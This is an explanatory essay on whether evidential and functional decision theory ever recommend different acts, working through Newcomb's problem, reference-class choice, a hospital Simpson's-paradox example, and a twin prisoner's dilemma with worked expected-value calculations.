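# Do Evidential and Functional Decision Theory Ever Recommend Different Choices?

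## What do evidential and functional decision theory tell an agent to do?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what each of its options will bring. Under most versions, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The versions differ over which probabilities to use in this calculation.

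Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act using the probability of each outcome given that the agent takes it, and so favours acts that would be good news. Functional decision theory (FDT), a newer proposal, treats the agent's reasoning as a mathematical function that takes in beliefs, goals and observations and outputs an act. It tells the agent to choose the output that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on the function's output. Causal decision theory (CDT), by comparison, tells the agent to choose the act with the best expected causal effects. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce, 2009) adds that this applies even when the act indicates bad outcomes that it does not cause.

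FDT's proponents present it as an improvement on both causal and evidential decision theory. Some readers think it recommends only what a careful evidential agent would already do, and that its real contribution is a better description of what choosing is. To judge between these views, we need exact statements of the evidential and functional rules.

### The evidential rule

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, puts EDT into plain English as the advice to take those actions that you would be glad to hear you had taken. The formal version, in the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, is to choose the act a that maximises

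E[V | OBS = x, ACT = a]

V is the value of the outcome to the agent, measured in dollars in the examples below. E stands for expectation, the average of V over everything the agent thinks possible, weighted by probability. The vertical bar means "given". OBS = x is the proposition that the agent has observed x, and ACT = a is the proposition that it takes act a. The rule excludes any act the agent gives probability zero, because the ordinary rules of probability don't define an average over such cases.

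An example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the rule. A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. She values passing at 1 and failing at −8 if she studies, and passing at 5 and failing at −2 if she doesn't, because she has fun only if she doesn't study. Whether she passes or fails, she is better off not having studied. But she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't. The expected value of studying is therefore 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1, and that of not studying is 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, so she should study.

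That calculation does not involve causes. The textbook counts this in EDT's favour, since probability is much better understood than causal influence. A second advantage is that EDT agrees with the theory of utility developed by Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher whose work EDT goes back to. On Jeffrey's theory, the value of a proposition is the average of the values of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition holds. "I study" is a proposition, and its value on this theory is exactly the number that EDT computes. Anyone who accepts the theory but rejects EDT must therefore hold that a rational agent sometimes picks a less desirable act when a more desirable one is available. Defenders of CDT do hold this, and defenders of FDT would have to hold it too in any case where FDT and EDT recommend different choices.

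### Conditioning and intervening

The upright bar in EDT's formula stands for conditioning, in which the agent treats a proposition as something it has learned and revises all its other probabilities by the ordinary rule. FDT also uses a different operation, intervening. An example with three variables, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes from Jeffrey, shows the difference. When the air pressure over a region drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and shortly afterwards a storm breaks. The drop in pressure causes both the fall in the mercury and the storm, but neither of these causes the other.

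Suppose the pressure drops on 20 days in every 100, and the barometer falls on exactly those days. Storms occur on 18 of those 20 days and on 4 of the other 80, so the overall probability of a storm is 22%. If you see that the barometer is low, you learn that the pressure is low, and conditioning on the reading should raise your probability of a storm to 90%. If you instead force the mercury down by hand, you learn nothing about the air, so your probability should stay at 22%.

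Forcing the mercury down is an intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave this operation its standard notation, in which do(barometer = low) means setting the barometer variable to low. Calculating the effects requires a graph as well as probabilities, with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. One sets the variable, recalculates everything that can be reached by following the arrows out of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. No arrow leads from the barometer to the storm, so the storm's probability does not change.

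The effect of an intervention depends on which variable it changes. Air pressure has arrows to both the barometer and the storm, so if a machine lowered the pressure, the probability of a storm would rise to 90%, the same as after reading the barometer. CDT applies the do operation to the agent's physical act, while FDT applies it further upstream.

### The functional rule

FDT tells the agent to choose the a that maximises

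E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

E, V, x and a mean the same as before. P is the agent's probability distribution, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The new term inside the brackets, FDT(P, G, x), is a variable in the agent's model of the world that represents the output of the agent's decision function (the function from beliefs, goals and observations to an act) when the inputs are P, G and x. To evaluate an act, the agent sets that variable to the act, lets everything that depends on it change, and calculates the expected value of the result.

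The rule refers to itself, which looks circular. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an agent can have a variable for its function's output without yet knowing the value, much as one can talk about the sum of two numbers before adding them. EDT conditions on the observation x, whereas FDT gives x to the function as an input. This difference matters only once the agent sees something that bears on its payoff.

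For this to work, the graph G has to include subjunctive dependence as well as causation. Yudkowsky and Soares use this term for the relation between things that compute the same function, or accurately model it, so that all of them would differ if the function's output did. Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too, even though no signal passes between them and their designs may differ. Barring an error, such as a cosmic ray upsetting a circuit, the displays have to agree because the sum has only one answer.

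In functional decision theory, ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down what a calculator in Paris displays would write something else if the display were different. Mere correlation is not subjunctive dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

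An older version of the calculator example, in Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), suggests that a causal graph could not capture the connection between the calculators by tracing them back to a common origin. One calculator is on Mars and the other on Venus, both are computing 123 × 456, and you know the exact initial state of each. In a causal graph, if you know all the causes of two events and neither causes the other, learning about one gives you no further information about the other. Yet if you have not done the multiplication yourself, reading 56,088 on the Martian display still lets you infer what the one on Venus shows. Yudkowsky therefore gives the result of the computation its own variable, with arrows running to both displays, and FDT treats the agent's decision function the same way. But a fixed function cannot give any output other than the one it gives,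 so most of what the agent supposes while deliberating is counterpossible, that is, logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions.

FDT had several forerunners. Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, sketched computational models of choice and counterfactual reasoning that were meant to fit a wholly mechanical universe. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked the reader to imagine being a program S that has received an input and must return an output. Every program that calls S, or a routine logically equivalent to S, will receive that same output. Dai proposed that the agent choose the output with the consequences it most prefers across all the programs it cares about. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, from the same period, expressed a similar idea using Pearl's graphs. The 2017 paper set out the rule under its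 present name, and Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, presented it to academic philosophers in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

### Newcomb's problem under both rules

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard test case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast the agent's choice, put the million in box B if and only if the forecast was one-boxing, and left.

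| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The evidential agent conditions on each act. Given that it takes one box, the probability that box B is full is 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000, but their own probabilities give $990,000.) Given that it takes both, the probability is 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The evidential agent therefore takes one box.

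The functional agent's graph has a variable for the output of its decision function. One arrow leads from this variable to the agent's act, and another leads to the prediction, which in turn has an arrow to the contents of box B. Setting the output to "one box" makes the agent take one box and puts the probability that box B is full at 0.99. Setting it to "two boxes" makes the agent take both and puts that probability at 0.01. The expected payoffs are the same as before, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the functional agent also takes one box. A CDT agent intervenes only on its act. The probability that box B is full is then the same for both acts, so two-boxing always comes out $1,000 ahead and the agent takes both boxes.

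The two theories agree at any level of predictor accuracy, not just 99%. If the predictor is right with probability q, both value one-boxing at q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000, so both switch to two-boxing once q falls below 0.5005. The barometer example shows why the values agree. The decision function corresponds to the air pressure, the act to the barometer reading, and the million to the storm. The evidential agent reads the barometer and the functional agent sets the pressure, and both arrive at the same probability of a storm as long as the barometer follows the pressure accurately.

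The two agents have different reasons for their choice. The evidential agent treats taking one box as strong evidence that it is the kind of agent that takes one box, and agents of that kind mostly find the million. The functional agent reasons from the fact that the predictor has an accurate model of the function the agent is now computing. If the function outputs "one box", the model almost surely does too, just as the second calculator's display almost surely matches the first's. This involves no signal travelling back in time, and Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that the functional agent doesn't believe in one.

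The two agents would give different reasons to someone who favours taking both boxes because the contents of box B are already settled and two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either column of the table. An evidential agent can reply that the student could have said the same about not studying. Comparing acts column by column is legitimate only if each column has the same probability whichever act one takes, and here that condition fails. Yudkowsky and Soares have the functional agent reply that changing the act while holding the prediction fixed means supposing that the agent's body does one thing while its decision function outputs another. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336.

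The two theories also answer a second objection differently. After this reasoning, the agent is nearly certain that it will take one box, and so about 99% sure that the million is in box B. Why not take the other $1,000 as well? The functional agent answers that it would take both boxes only if its function gave a different output, and the predictor would very probably have foreseen that and left box B empty. The evidential agent can answer without any claim about functions, because learning that it had taken both boxes would be evidence that box B is empty, however unlikely it had thought that choice was.

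EDT and FDT give different reasons for choosing an act, but they can recommend different acts only if they assign different probabilities to an act's consequences, as Yudkowsky observed of EDT and CDT. For their choices to differ, the probabilities an agent gets by learning that it has taken an act must differ from those it gets by setting the output of its decision function, by enough to change which act ranks highest. Yudkowsky and Soares believe they have found several problems where this happens. Whether they are right depends partly on which agents and situations an evidential agent should draw its probabilities from, which EDT's formula does not specify.

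## What does it mean for an evidential agent to choose its reference class?

Some people hold that EDT and FDT need never recommend different choices if the evidential agent may choose its reference class, meaning the agents and evidence from which it draws its probabilities. This claim appears mainly in informal discussion and is seldom stated exactly, and prominent publications on FDT deny it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents earn more than EDT agents in two well-known problems, the smoking lesion and Parfit's hitchhiker. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, accept that the two theories agree in Newcomb's problem. But they revive the philosopher David Lewis's charge that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational" by having agents manage the news they receive, and they do not think FDT has this fault.

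### Three versions of the claim

The strongest version of the claim that EDT and FDT always agree is that, for every problem, probability distribution P, graph G and observation x, their formulas pick the same act. A single problem in which the same beliefs lead the two rules to different acts would refute it. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that FDT sometimes recommends an option that is certain to be worse than another. If that is right, this version is false, because an evidential agent never picks an option when it is certain that another pays more.

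A weaker version holds that for every problem there is some reference class that would lead an evidential agent to the act FDT recommends, though the class may change from problem to problem. To refute it, a critic must find a problem in which every permissible class leads the agent to an act FDT does not recommend. How hard that is depends on which classes are permissible.

The claim could also be that the two rules agree in every problem a well-informed agent could face, even if they differ for agents who are ignorant or confused. To refute this version, a critic must describe an agent who knows everything relevant and still gets different recommendations from the two rules. For the test to be fair, someone has to define "well-informed" before looking at the cases. Otherwise a defender can dismiss any counterexample by saying that its agent lacked relevant knowledge.

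### A patient deciding whether to go to hospital

Suppose that 10% of the people with a certain disease are gravely ill and the rest are mildly ill. Of the gravely ill, 90% go to hospital, and of the mildly ill, 10% do. Hospital treatment helps both groups. It cuts the death rate from 50% to 30% among the gravely ill, and from 2% to 1% among the mildly ill. For 10,000 patients, the figures are:

| | Go to hospital | Die there | Stay at home | Die there |
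|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravely ill | 900 | 270 (30%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 900 | 9 (1%) | 8,100 | 162 (2%) |
| All patients | 1,800 | 279 (15.5%) | 8,200 | 212 (2.6%) |

In the bottom row, patients who go to hospital are six times as likely to die as those who stay at home, although in each row above they are less likely to die. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because half the patients in hospital are gravely ill, compared with about one in eighty of those at home.

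An evidential patient who draws her probabilities from all 10,000 people will stay at home. If she knows how ill she is, she can draw them from the row for people who are as ill as she is, and she will go to hospital.

Most real patients know something in between. Suppose that a patient has a high fever and that two thirds of feverish patients are gravely ill. Suppose also that the severity of the illness affects people's choices only by giving them a fever. Then two thirds of the feverish patients who go to hospital are gravely ill, and so are two thirds of those who stay at home. Her risk of dying is 2/3 × 30% + 1/3 × 1% = 20.3% in hospital and 2/3 × 50% + 1/3 × 2% = 34% at home, so she should go. The fever screens off her choice from her illness: once she knows about the fever, her choice is no further evidence of how ill she is. The tickle defence of EDT applies the same idea to an agent's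 knowledge of its own desires.

FDT recommends hospital whatever the patient knows. No arrow leads from the output of her decision function to how ill she already is, so setting the output doesn't change the probability that she is gravely ill. If she has only the overall figures, that probability stays at 10%, and her risk is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1% = 3.9% in hospital and 6.8% at home.

The two theories would therefore give opposite advice to a patient who had only the overall figures and took herself to be a random member of the 10,000. If a patient can have such beliefs, this refutes the same-beliefs version. A defender of EDT may reply that no careful patient would have them, since someone deciding whether to go to hospital knows how she feels. But the defender would then be abandoning the same-beliefs version for the well-informed one.

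### Statistical and self-locating classes

The 10,000 patients are a statistical reference class, a set of agents and situations used to estimate the probability of an outcome given an act. "Reference class" has another meaning in anthropic reasoning, the study of what people can infer from existing as the particular observers they are. There, it means a set of observers that someone thinks she might be, which we can call a self-locating reference class.

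Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she creates one human. If it lands tails, she creates one human and nine robots, all of them conscious. You wake up knowing this and find that you are human. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class. If the class includes the robots, you were certain to be human after heads but had only a one-in-ten chance after tails, so your probability for tails should fall to 1/11. If the class contains only humans, your probability for tails stays at 1/2.

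*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* considers evidential agents who apply this assumption to a reference class of "observer-moments", brief stretches of an observer's experience. It also considers agents who follow the rival Self-Indication Assumption, which favours possible worlds with more observers in one's own situation.

The hospital patient knows which person she is, and she uses her class to find out what happens to people who act one way or the other. In the coin example, nobody has to act. Someone who claims that EDT matches FDT "for some reference class" might mean either kind of class, and the difference matters for an agent who suspects it is a predictor's simulation.

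### How free is the choice?

EDT as usually stated seems to leave the agent no choice of reference class. Its formula conditions on OBS = x, where x is everything the agent has observed, so a patient with a fever can't ignore the fever just because she prefers the statistics for the whole population. Taken strictly, this requirement limits her reference class to people who share all her evidence, and she is probably the only one.

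In practice, people settle for a rough match. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), one can apply EDT by watching similar agents face the same decision problem, recording what each observed, did and received, and estimating the probability of each payoff from these records. This makes EDT easier to apply than CDT, which needs data from interventions. But this method leaves open which agents count as similar. All 10,000 people in the hospital example have the same disease and face the same choice, yet a feverish patient who relied on the figures for all of them would make the wrong decision.

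Arif Ahmed's *Evidential Decision Theory* defends EDT without requiring a reference class. He gives the example of a bettor in 2011 who wants to know the probability that the horse Red Cadeaux will win the Melbourne Cup. Red Cadeaux has never run in that race or against its rival Dunaden, and its other races took place in widely varying conditions. There is no natural class of past events to consult, but the bettor can still be 75% confident that Red Cadeaux will win and use that figure to calculate expected values. Ahmed treats an agent's beliefs and desires as the inputs to a decision theory and a recommendation as its output. On this view, an agent picks a reference class as part of forming her beliefs, before she applies EDT.

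If so, the agent's freedom is quite limited, because nobody should form beliefs by picking the class with the most welcome figures. The feverish patient could tell herself that she belongs with the mildly ill people in hospital, of whom only 1% die, but she would have no reason to believe it. Nor can she choose the class with the highest expected value, because she would need probabilities from some class to calculate that value. She can only judge which resemblances matter. If she has figures for people of her age, people with her fever and people in her town, but none for people who fit all three descriptions, two sensible patients in her position might arrive at different probabilities.

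### A class for every theory

Suppose we ignore these limits and allow any class at all. The some-class version then becomes true by construction, at least whenever the agent may also set aside inconvenient observations. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, explains how this works for EDT and CDT. Imagine a gene that causes both smoking and cancer, in a world where smoking itself does no harm. CDT tells people who enjoy smoking to smoke. An evidential agent can copy this advice by stipulating a probability distribution Q in which the probability of cancer given smoking equals P(cancer | do(smoking)), and likewise for not smoking. Formally, Q is an ordinary conditional probability distribution, so the agent is following EDT to the letter. The same trick works for FDT if the agent stipulates that

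Q(outcome | ACT = a) = P(outcome | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

An agent can do something similar with real records. Suppose 1,000 people have played Newcomb's problem, half of them took one box, and the predictor was right 99% of the time. Then 495 of the one-boxers found the million and 5 did not, while 5 of the two-boxers found it and 495 did not. The agent could choose a reference class of just 20 of these players, 5 from each of these four groups. In this class, box B is full half the time for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000.

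EDT agrees with CDT when applied to the 20 players and with FDT when applied to all 1,000. CDT and FDT disagree about Newcomb's problem, so EDT can't be equivalent to both. Finding a class that makes EDT match a theory therefore doesn't show that EDT is equivalent to that theory.

Vassend says that several reviewers and commentators objected to his argument because EDT only tells agents what to do with their probabilities, not how to arrive at them. He answers that the distinction between EDT and CDT then almost disappears, so the debate has substance only if there are limits on how people may justify an evidential probability. The comparison with FDT needs such limits too. For the some-class version to have content, its defenders have to supply a rule that picks the class without first checking what FDT recommends.

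The obvious candidate is the requirement to use all of one's evidence at the time of choosing. This requirement doesn't depend on FDT, and it gives the right answer for the patient who knows about her fever. It also stops her from making the class too narrow. Suppose the hospital saves lives only by giving people antibiotics. Then going to hospital makes no difference to survival among equally ill patients who get antibiotics, or among equally ill patients who don't. A patient who used these narrower classes would see no reason to go. But she doesn't yet know whether she will get antibiotics, so the requirement doesn't let her condition on it.

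If agents must use all their evidence, however, they can't freely choose their reference class. The some-class version then becomes the claim that EDT and FDT agree for agents who use their evidence properly, which is close to the well-informed version.

Using all the evidence may also require causal knowledge. An evidential patient might argue that the overall figures linking hospital visits to grave illness don't apply to her, because other patients went on impulse and she is calculating expected values. The same argument would wrongly lead her to dismiss deaths from death cap mushrooms, since the people who ate them didn't calculate expected values either. The mushroom poisons people however they came to eat it, whereas the link between going to hospital and being gravely ill depends on how patients decide whether to go. Statistics alone may not reveal this difference, because different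 causal graphs can produce exactly the same probabilities.

A defender of EDT can answer that beliefs about causes are evidence like any other, and that an evidential agent may use them to work out her conditional probabilities. Vassend accepts that EDT is compatible with any account of causal influence. But he points out that much of the historical motivation for EDT was to avoid causal assumptions, and that defenders who allow themselves every kind of causal reasoning can trivially copy CDT.

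### A computer best left alone

Vassend's main argument is that even careful conditioning can't always reproduce causal reasoning. Evidential agents can usually avoid being misled if they condition on confounders, which influence both the act and the outcome, as the severity of the illness does in the hospital example. But he gives a case with no confounder to condition on.

Suppose your computer usually works but sometimes freezes. You know nothing about repairs, and there is no repair shop nearby. It is better to leave the computer alone, because tinkering will lower the probability that it works, which would otherwise stay the same.

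Vassend models this kind of case with three two-valued variables, U, X and E. U influences X, and both influence E, which represents whether the system works. The system works exactly when U and X match. U is about equally likely to be in either state, and X usually matches it. If, for example, U is in each state with probability 0.5 and X matches it 90% of the time, the system works with probability 0.9. You can force X into either state or go to the cinema. Forcing X stops it from responding to U, so the probability that the system works falls to 0.5.

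Three probabilities that seem natural here are inconsistent unless you are certain to go to the cinema: 0.9 that the system works, 0.9 that it works given that you go to the cinema, and 0.5 that it works given that you force X. The overall probability is the average of the probabilities given each act, weighted by how likely you are to take that act. If you are 80% likely to go to the cinema and 10% likely to force X each way, the average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.82. Vassend's argument doesn't assume that agents assign probabilities to their own acts, only that their other beliefs are consistent with some such assignment.

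The version of CDT that Vassend defends avoids the conflict by using more than one probability distribution. One describes the system when nobody interferes, and the others describe it after each possible intervention. Going to the cinema, by definition, leaves the original distribution unchanged.

An evidential agent can still choose correctly, because it can reason that going to the cinema raises the probability that the computer works above the overall probability, which accounts for the risk of tinkering. In the numerical example, the probability is 0.9 given the cinema and 0.5 given either way of forcing X, so EDT recommends the cinema.

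Vassend considers this reply and objects that the agent could no longer base its overall probability on experience. If your computer malfunctions about once every three weeks, it is natural to be about two-thirds confident that it will get through the next week. Under EDT, he says, that confidence would have to depend on how likely you are to tinker. But if the record comes from weeks in which you left the computer alone, an evidential agent can use it to estimate how likely the computer is to work given that you leave it alone, which is the probability EDT needs.

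Vassend compares only EDT and CDT, but we can infer what FDT recommends from its formula. Nobody is predicting your choice and nothing else computes your decision function, so the function's output affects the computer only through your act. Setting the output to "cinema" makes the probability 0.9, and setting it to either way of forcing X makes it 0.5. FDT therefore recommends the cinema too.

If Vassend's argument counts against EDT, it probably also counts against FDT, which seems to have the same defect. If nothing in the agent's graph is upstream of its decision function's output, the overall probability that the computer works is again an average over the possible outputs, and the same weights again give 0.82. The argument does not refute any version of the equivalence claim, because EDT and FDT recommend the same act here.

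### Everyone who runs my algorithm

Another possible rule is that an agent's reference class should consist of everyone who runs its algorithm. The evidential rationale is that an agent that uses all its evidence should use what it knows about its own reasoning. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests something similar in a criticism of FDT. He asks why Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent suppose a mathematical falsehood, when it could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses A in the present problem. Some possible agents do choose A, so this is an ordinary proposition that could be true or false, and an evidential agent could condition on it without any addition to its decision theory.

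However, "everyone who runs my algorithm" has a serious drawback as a statistical class, because agents who run the same deterministic algorithm on the same inputs all do the same thing. If the algorithm's output in Newcomb's problem is "one box", nobody in the class takes both boxes, so the records contain no data on what happens to people who do. Including agents with similar algorithms would add some variety, but the agent choosing the class would then have to decide which similarities matter.

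A better solution uses Ahmed's point about confidence. Until the agent finishes deliberating, it doesn't know what its algorithm will output, but it can still have some degree of confidence in each outcome given each possible output, even without frequencies. But it is then reasoning about a variable that represents its algorithm's output, much as a functional agent does.

It is also hard to say who belongs in the class. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* cites the philosopher William MacAskill on the difficulty of formally defining when two algorithms are the same, and uses a more practical notion of equivalence instead. One patient might go to hospital whenever her temperature passes 39°C, while another follows the same rule except on 29 February. Whether they run the same algorithm depends on whether we compare their complete rules or only what the rules imply today. A functional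 agent faces the same question when it draws its graph, which must show everything that subjunctively depends on its decision function. An evidential agent who adopts this class therefore needs much the same information as a functional agent.

Whether this rule is just FDT depends on the agent's reason for leaving out other correlations. Suppose the feverish patient learns that, among people who reason exactly as she does from the same symptoms, the gravely ill are more likely to end up in hospital because their relatives take them there whatever they decide. If she counts ending up in hospital as her act, EDT requires her to consider this correlation because it is part of her evidence. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats the decision function as the sole cause of the act, so its model leaves out the correlation. If she ignores the correlation only because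 it does not arise from her algorithm, she has adopted FDT. If she instead has evidence that no such correlation exists, she can use this reference class on evidential grounds, and her agreement with FDT is no longer true by construction.

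## When must the two theories agree, and what happens with agents who are only similar?

Yudkowsky and Soares state a condition under which EDT, CDT and FDT all choose the same act. Suppose that everything that correlates with the agent's act does so because the act causes it, with one permitted exception, the output of the agent's own decision function. Then, for an agent who has observed nothing,

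E[V | ACT = a] = E[V | do(ACT = a)] = E[V | do(FDT(P, G) = a)]

Many everyday choices come close to this. If you pick a hummus sandwich over an avocado one, you will eat hummus because you picked it, and nobody has predicted your choice. The expected value is the same whether you learn that you picked hummus, intervene on your act, or set your decision function to output "hummus".

Levinstein and Soares repeat the condition and add that the theories disagree when it fails. The added claim is too strong for EDT and FDT. In Newcomb's problem, both theories recommend taking one box, even though the contents of box B correlate with the act and the act doesn't cause them.

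### A wider condition

Write F for the output of the agent's decision function. If the agent has observed nothing, EDT and FDT give an act the same value whenever both of these equalities hold:

E[V | ACT = a] = E[V | F = a] = E[V | do(F = a)]

The equality on the left holds if the agent always does what its function outputs, because learning the act is then equivalent to learning the output. The equality on the right holds if nothing that influences F also influences the payoff by another route. Conditioning on a variable differs from setting it only when the variable is evidence about its own causes, as the barometer reading is.

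Together, these imply more broadly that EDT and FDT must agree whenever every correlation between the act and the payoff runs through the decision function's output, as in Newcomb's problem. They can also agree when this condition fails, since they can value the acts differently and still rank them the same way. The condition covers only agents who have observed nothing, because EDT conditions on observations and FDT doesn't. It therefore excludes MacAskill's Bomb case, in which the agent has read the prediction before choosing.

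Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which the equality on the left fails. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance, say one in a million, that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she would then need a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she also thinks the chance that her function outputs "$100" is only one in a million. If she learns that she took $100, a ray is as likely an explanation as her own reasoning. Taking $100 is then worth $100 − 0.5 × $1,000 = −$400, so EDT tells her to take $1. FDT tells her to take $100, because her function's output has no effect on cosmic rays.

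This disagreement depends on a very odd belief, that her function has practically no chance of outputting "$100". If she gives it even one chance in ten thousand, the probability that a ray has hit her, given that she takes the $100, falls to about 1%. Taking the $100 is then worth about $90, and EDT recommends it too. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the belief confirms itself, because an evidential agent who holds it takes the $100 only when a ray has hit her.

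Murder Lesion, a case that Levinstein and Soares take from Joyce, does not depend on such a belief. You are aiming a gun at a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes them bolder but also makes their hands shake. Of people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. A hit has a value of 10, a miss has a value of −30 because it enrages the despot, and not shooting has a value of 0. In a group of 100 people, 24 shoot and 16 of them miss, so an evidential agent who relies on these figures values shooting at (16 × −30 + 8 × 10) / 24, or about −17, and does not shoot.

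Levinstein and Soares work out a version in which inborn wiring sometimes makes people shoot or hold back regardless of what their decision function outputs, and the lesion affects only which of the two the wiring makes them do. When the decision function is in control, the probability of the lesion is still 20%. Shooting is then worth 0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so FDT recommends it. But an evidential agent who knew her decision function was in control would use the same 20% and shoot as well.

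The equality on the right may fail when someone isn't sure what her own beliefs and goals are. Levinstein and Soares point out that a lesion can't be upstream of F, because a function's output for given inputs is a fixed mathematical fact. But a lesion or an upbringing can affect the inputs by shaping her beliefs and goals, so she may learn about her upbringing from her choice.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

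In the prisoner's dilemma, two players must each cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Yudkowsky and Soares use these payoffs:

| | She cooperates | She defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 each | You get $0, she gets $1,001,000 |
| You defect | You get $1,001,000, she gets $0 | $1,000 each |

Suppose the other player is your perfect psychological twin, who sits in another room and reasons exactly as you do. CDT recommends defecting, since your act can't affect hers and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever she does. EDT recommends cooperating, because your cooperation is evidence that she cooperated too. FDT also recommends cooperating, because the same function determines both choices. Every correlation here arises from that function's output, so EDT and FDT must agree.

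Now suppose that the other player matches your choice with probability r, whichever choice you make. Cooperating and defecting are then worth exactly what one-boxing and two-boxing are worth when Newcomb's predictor is right with probability r, so EDT recommends cooperating when r exceeds 0.5005. The values match because, as Lewis showed, the two problems have the same structure, in which the other player's cooperation corresponds to the full box.

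Let c be the probability that she cooperates if you do, and d the probability that she cooperates if you defect. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × c and defecting $1,000 + $1,000,000 × d, so you should cooperate if c − d is greater than 0.001. EDT and FDT can both use this rule, but they interpret "if" differently. EDT calculates c and d by conditioning on your act, while FDT calculates them by setting your function's output.

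### Where a 60% match comes from

Few people ever meet a perfect twin. Suppose instead that you are playing someone who resembles you, and that pairs of players like yours make the same choice 60% of the time.

In 10% of pairs, both players run the same decision function on the same inputs, so they always match. In the other 90%, the players share nothing relevant except the kind of home they grew up in. Half of all pairs come from trusting homes, where two thirds of people cooperate, and half come from wary homes, where one third do. Two people from the same kind of home who choose independently match with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. The overall match rate is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.6.

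Suppose first that you don't know which kind of home you come from. EDT uses the whole correlation, so c is 0.6 and d is 0.4. FDT counts only the part that comes from the shared function. Setting your output to "cooperate" doesn't change how anyone grew up, so a player who doesn't share your function still has a 50% chance of cooperating. For FDT, c is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 and d is 0.45.

The difference between c and d is 0.2 under EDT and 0.1 under FDT. Both are far above 0.001, so both theories recommend cooperating. But if the reward for defecting were $150,000 instead of $1,000, the threshold would rise to 0.15, and the theories would disagree:

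| | Cooperate | Defect for an extra $1,000 | Defect for an extra $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, upbringing unknown | $600,000 | $401,000 | $550,000 |
| FDT, upbringing unknown | $550,000 | $451,000 | $600,000 |
| Either theory, trusting home known | $700,000 | $601,000 | $750,000 |

The last row shows what happens if you know that you and the other player come from trusting homes. Someone who doesn't share your function now has a two-thirds chance of cooperating whatever you do, so under both theories c is 0.1 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.7 and d is 0.6. Knowing about your upbringing screens off the correlation that came from it, but the correlation from shared reasoning remains because you still don't know what you will conclude. With $150,000 at stake, both theories now recommend defecting.

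With the original $1,000, the theories disagree only if there is almost no shared reasoning. FDT recommends cooperating as long as the probability that the other player shares your function is above 0.1%. If that probability is zero and the whole 60% comes from upbringing, cooperating is worth $500,000 under FDT and defecting is worth $501,000, so an FDT agent defects, while an evidential agent who doesn't know her upbringing still cooperates.

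The 10% is harder to estimate for FDT than for EDT, though. Records of past games can show how often players match, but not how many of the matches come from shared reasoning. Real similarity is also less clear-cut than in the example, where a player either shares your function or doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect copy weakens the dependence without eliminating it. Levinstein and Soares agree that the output of a decent approximation of you should vary with yours, but say that FDT needs a theory of similarity between functions and that nobody has a full one. They suggest that an agent can partly infer such dependencies from its conditional probabilities, in which case FDT would have to take some of its inputs from EDT's calculation.

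### Predicting by nationality

A predictor can also exploit a resemblance without modelling anyone's reasoning. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines that Scots tend to one-box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to two-box, and that the predictor bases its predictions on nationality. He argues that FDT will treat this as a mere statistical correlation and recommend two-boxing. He thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory.

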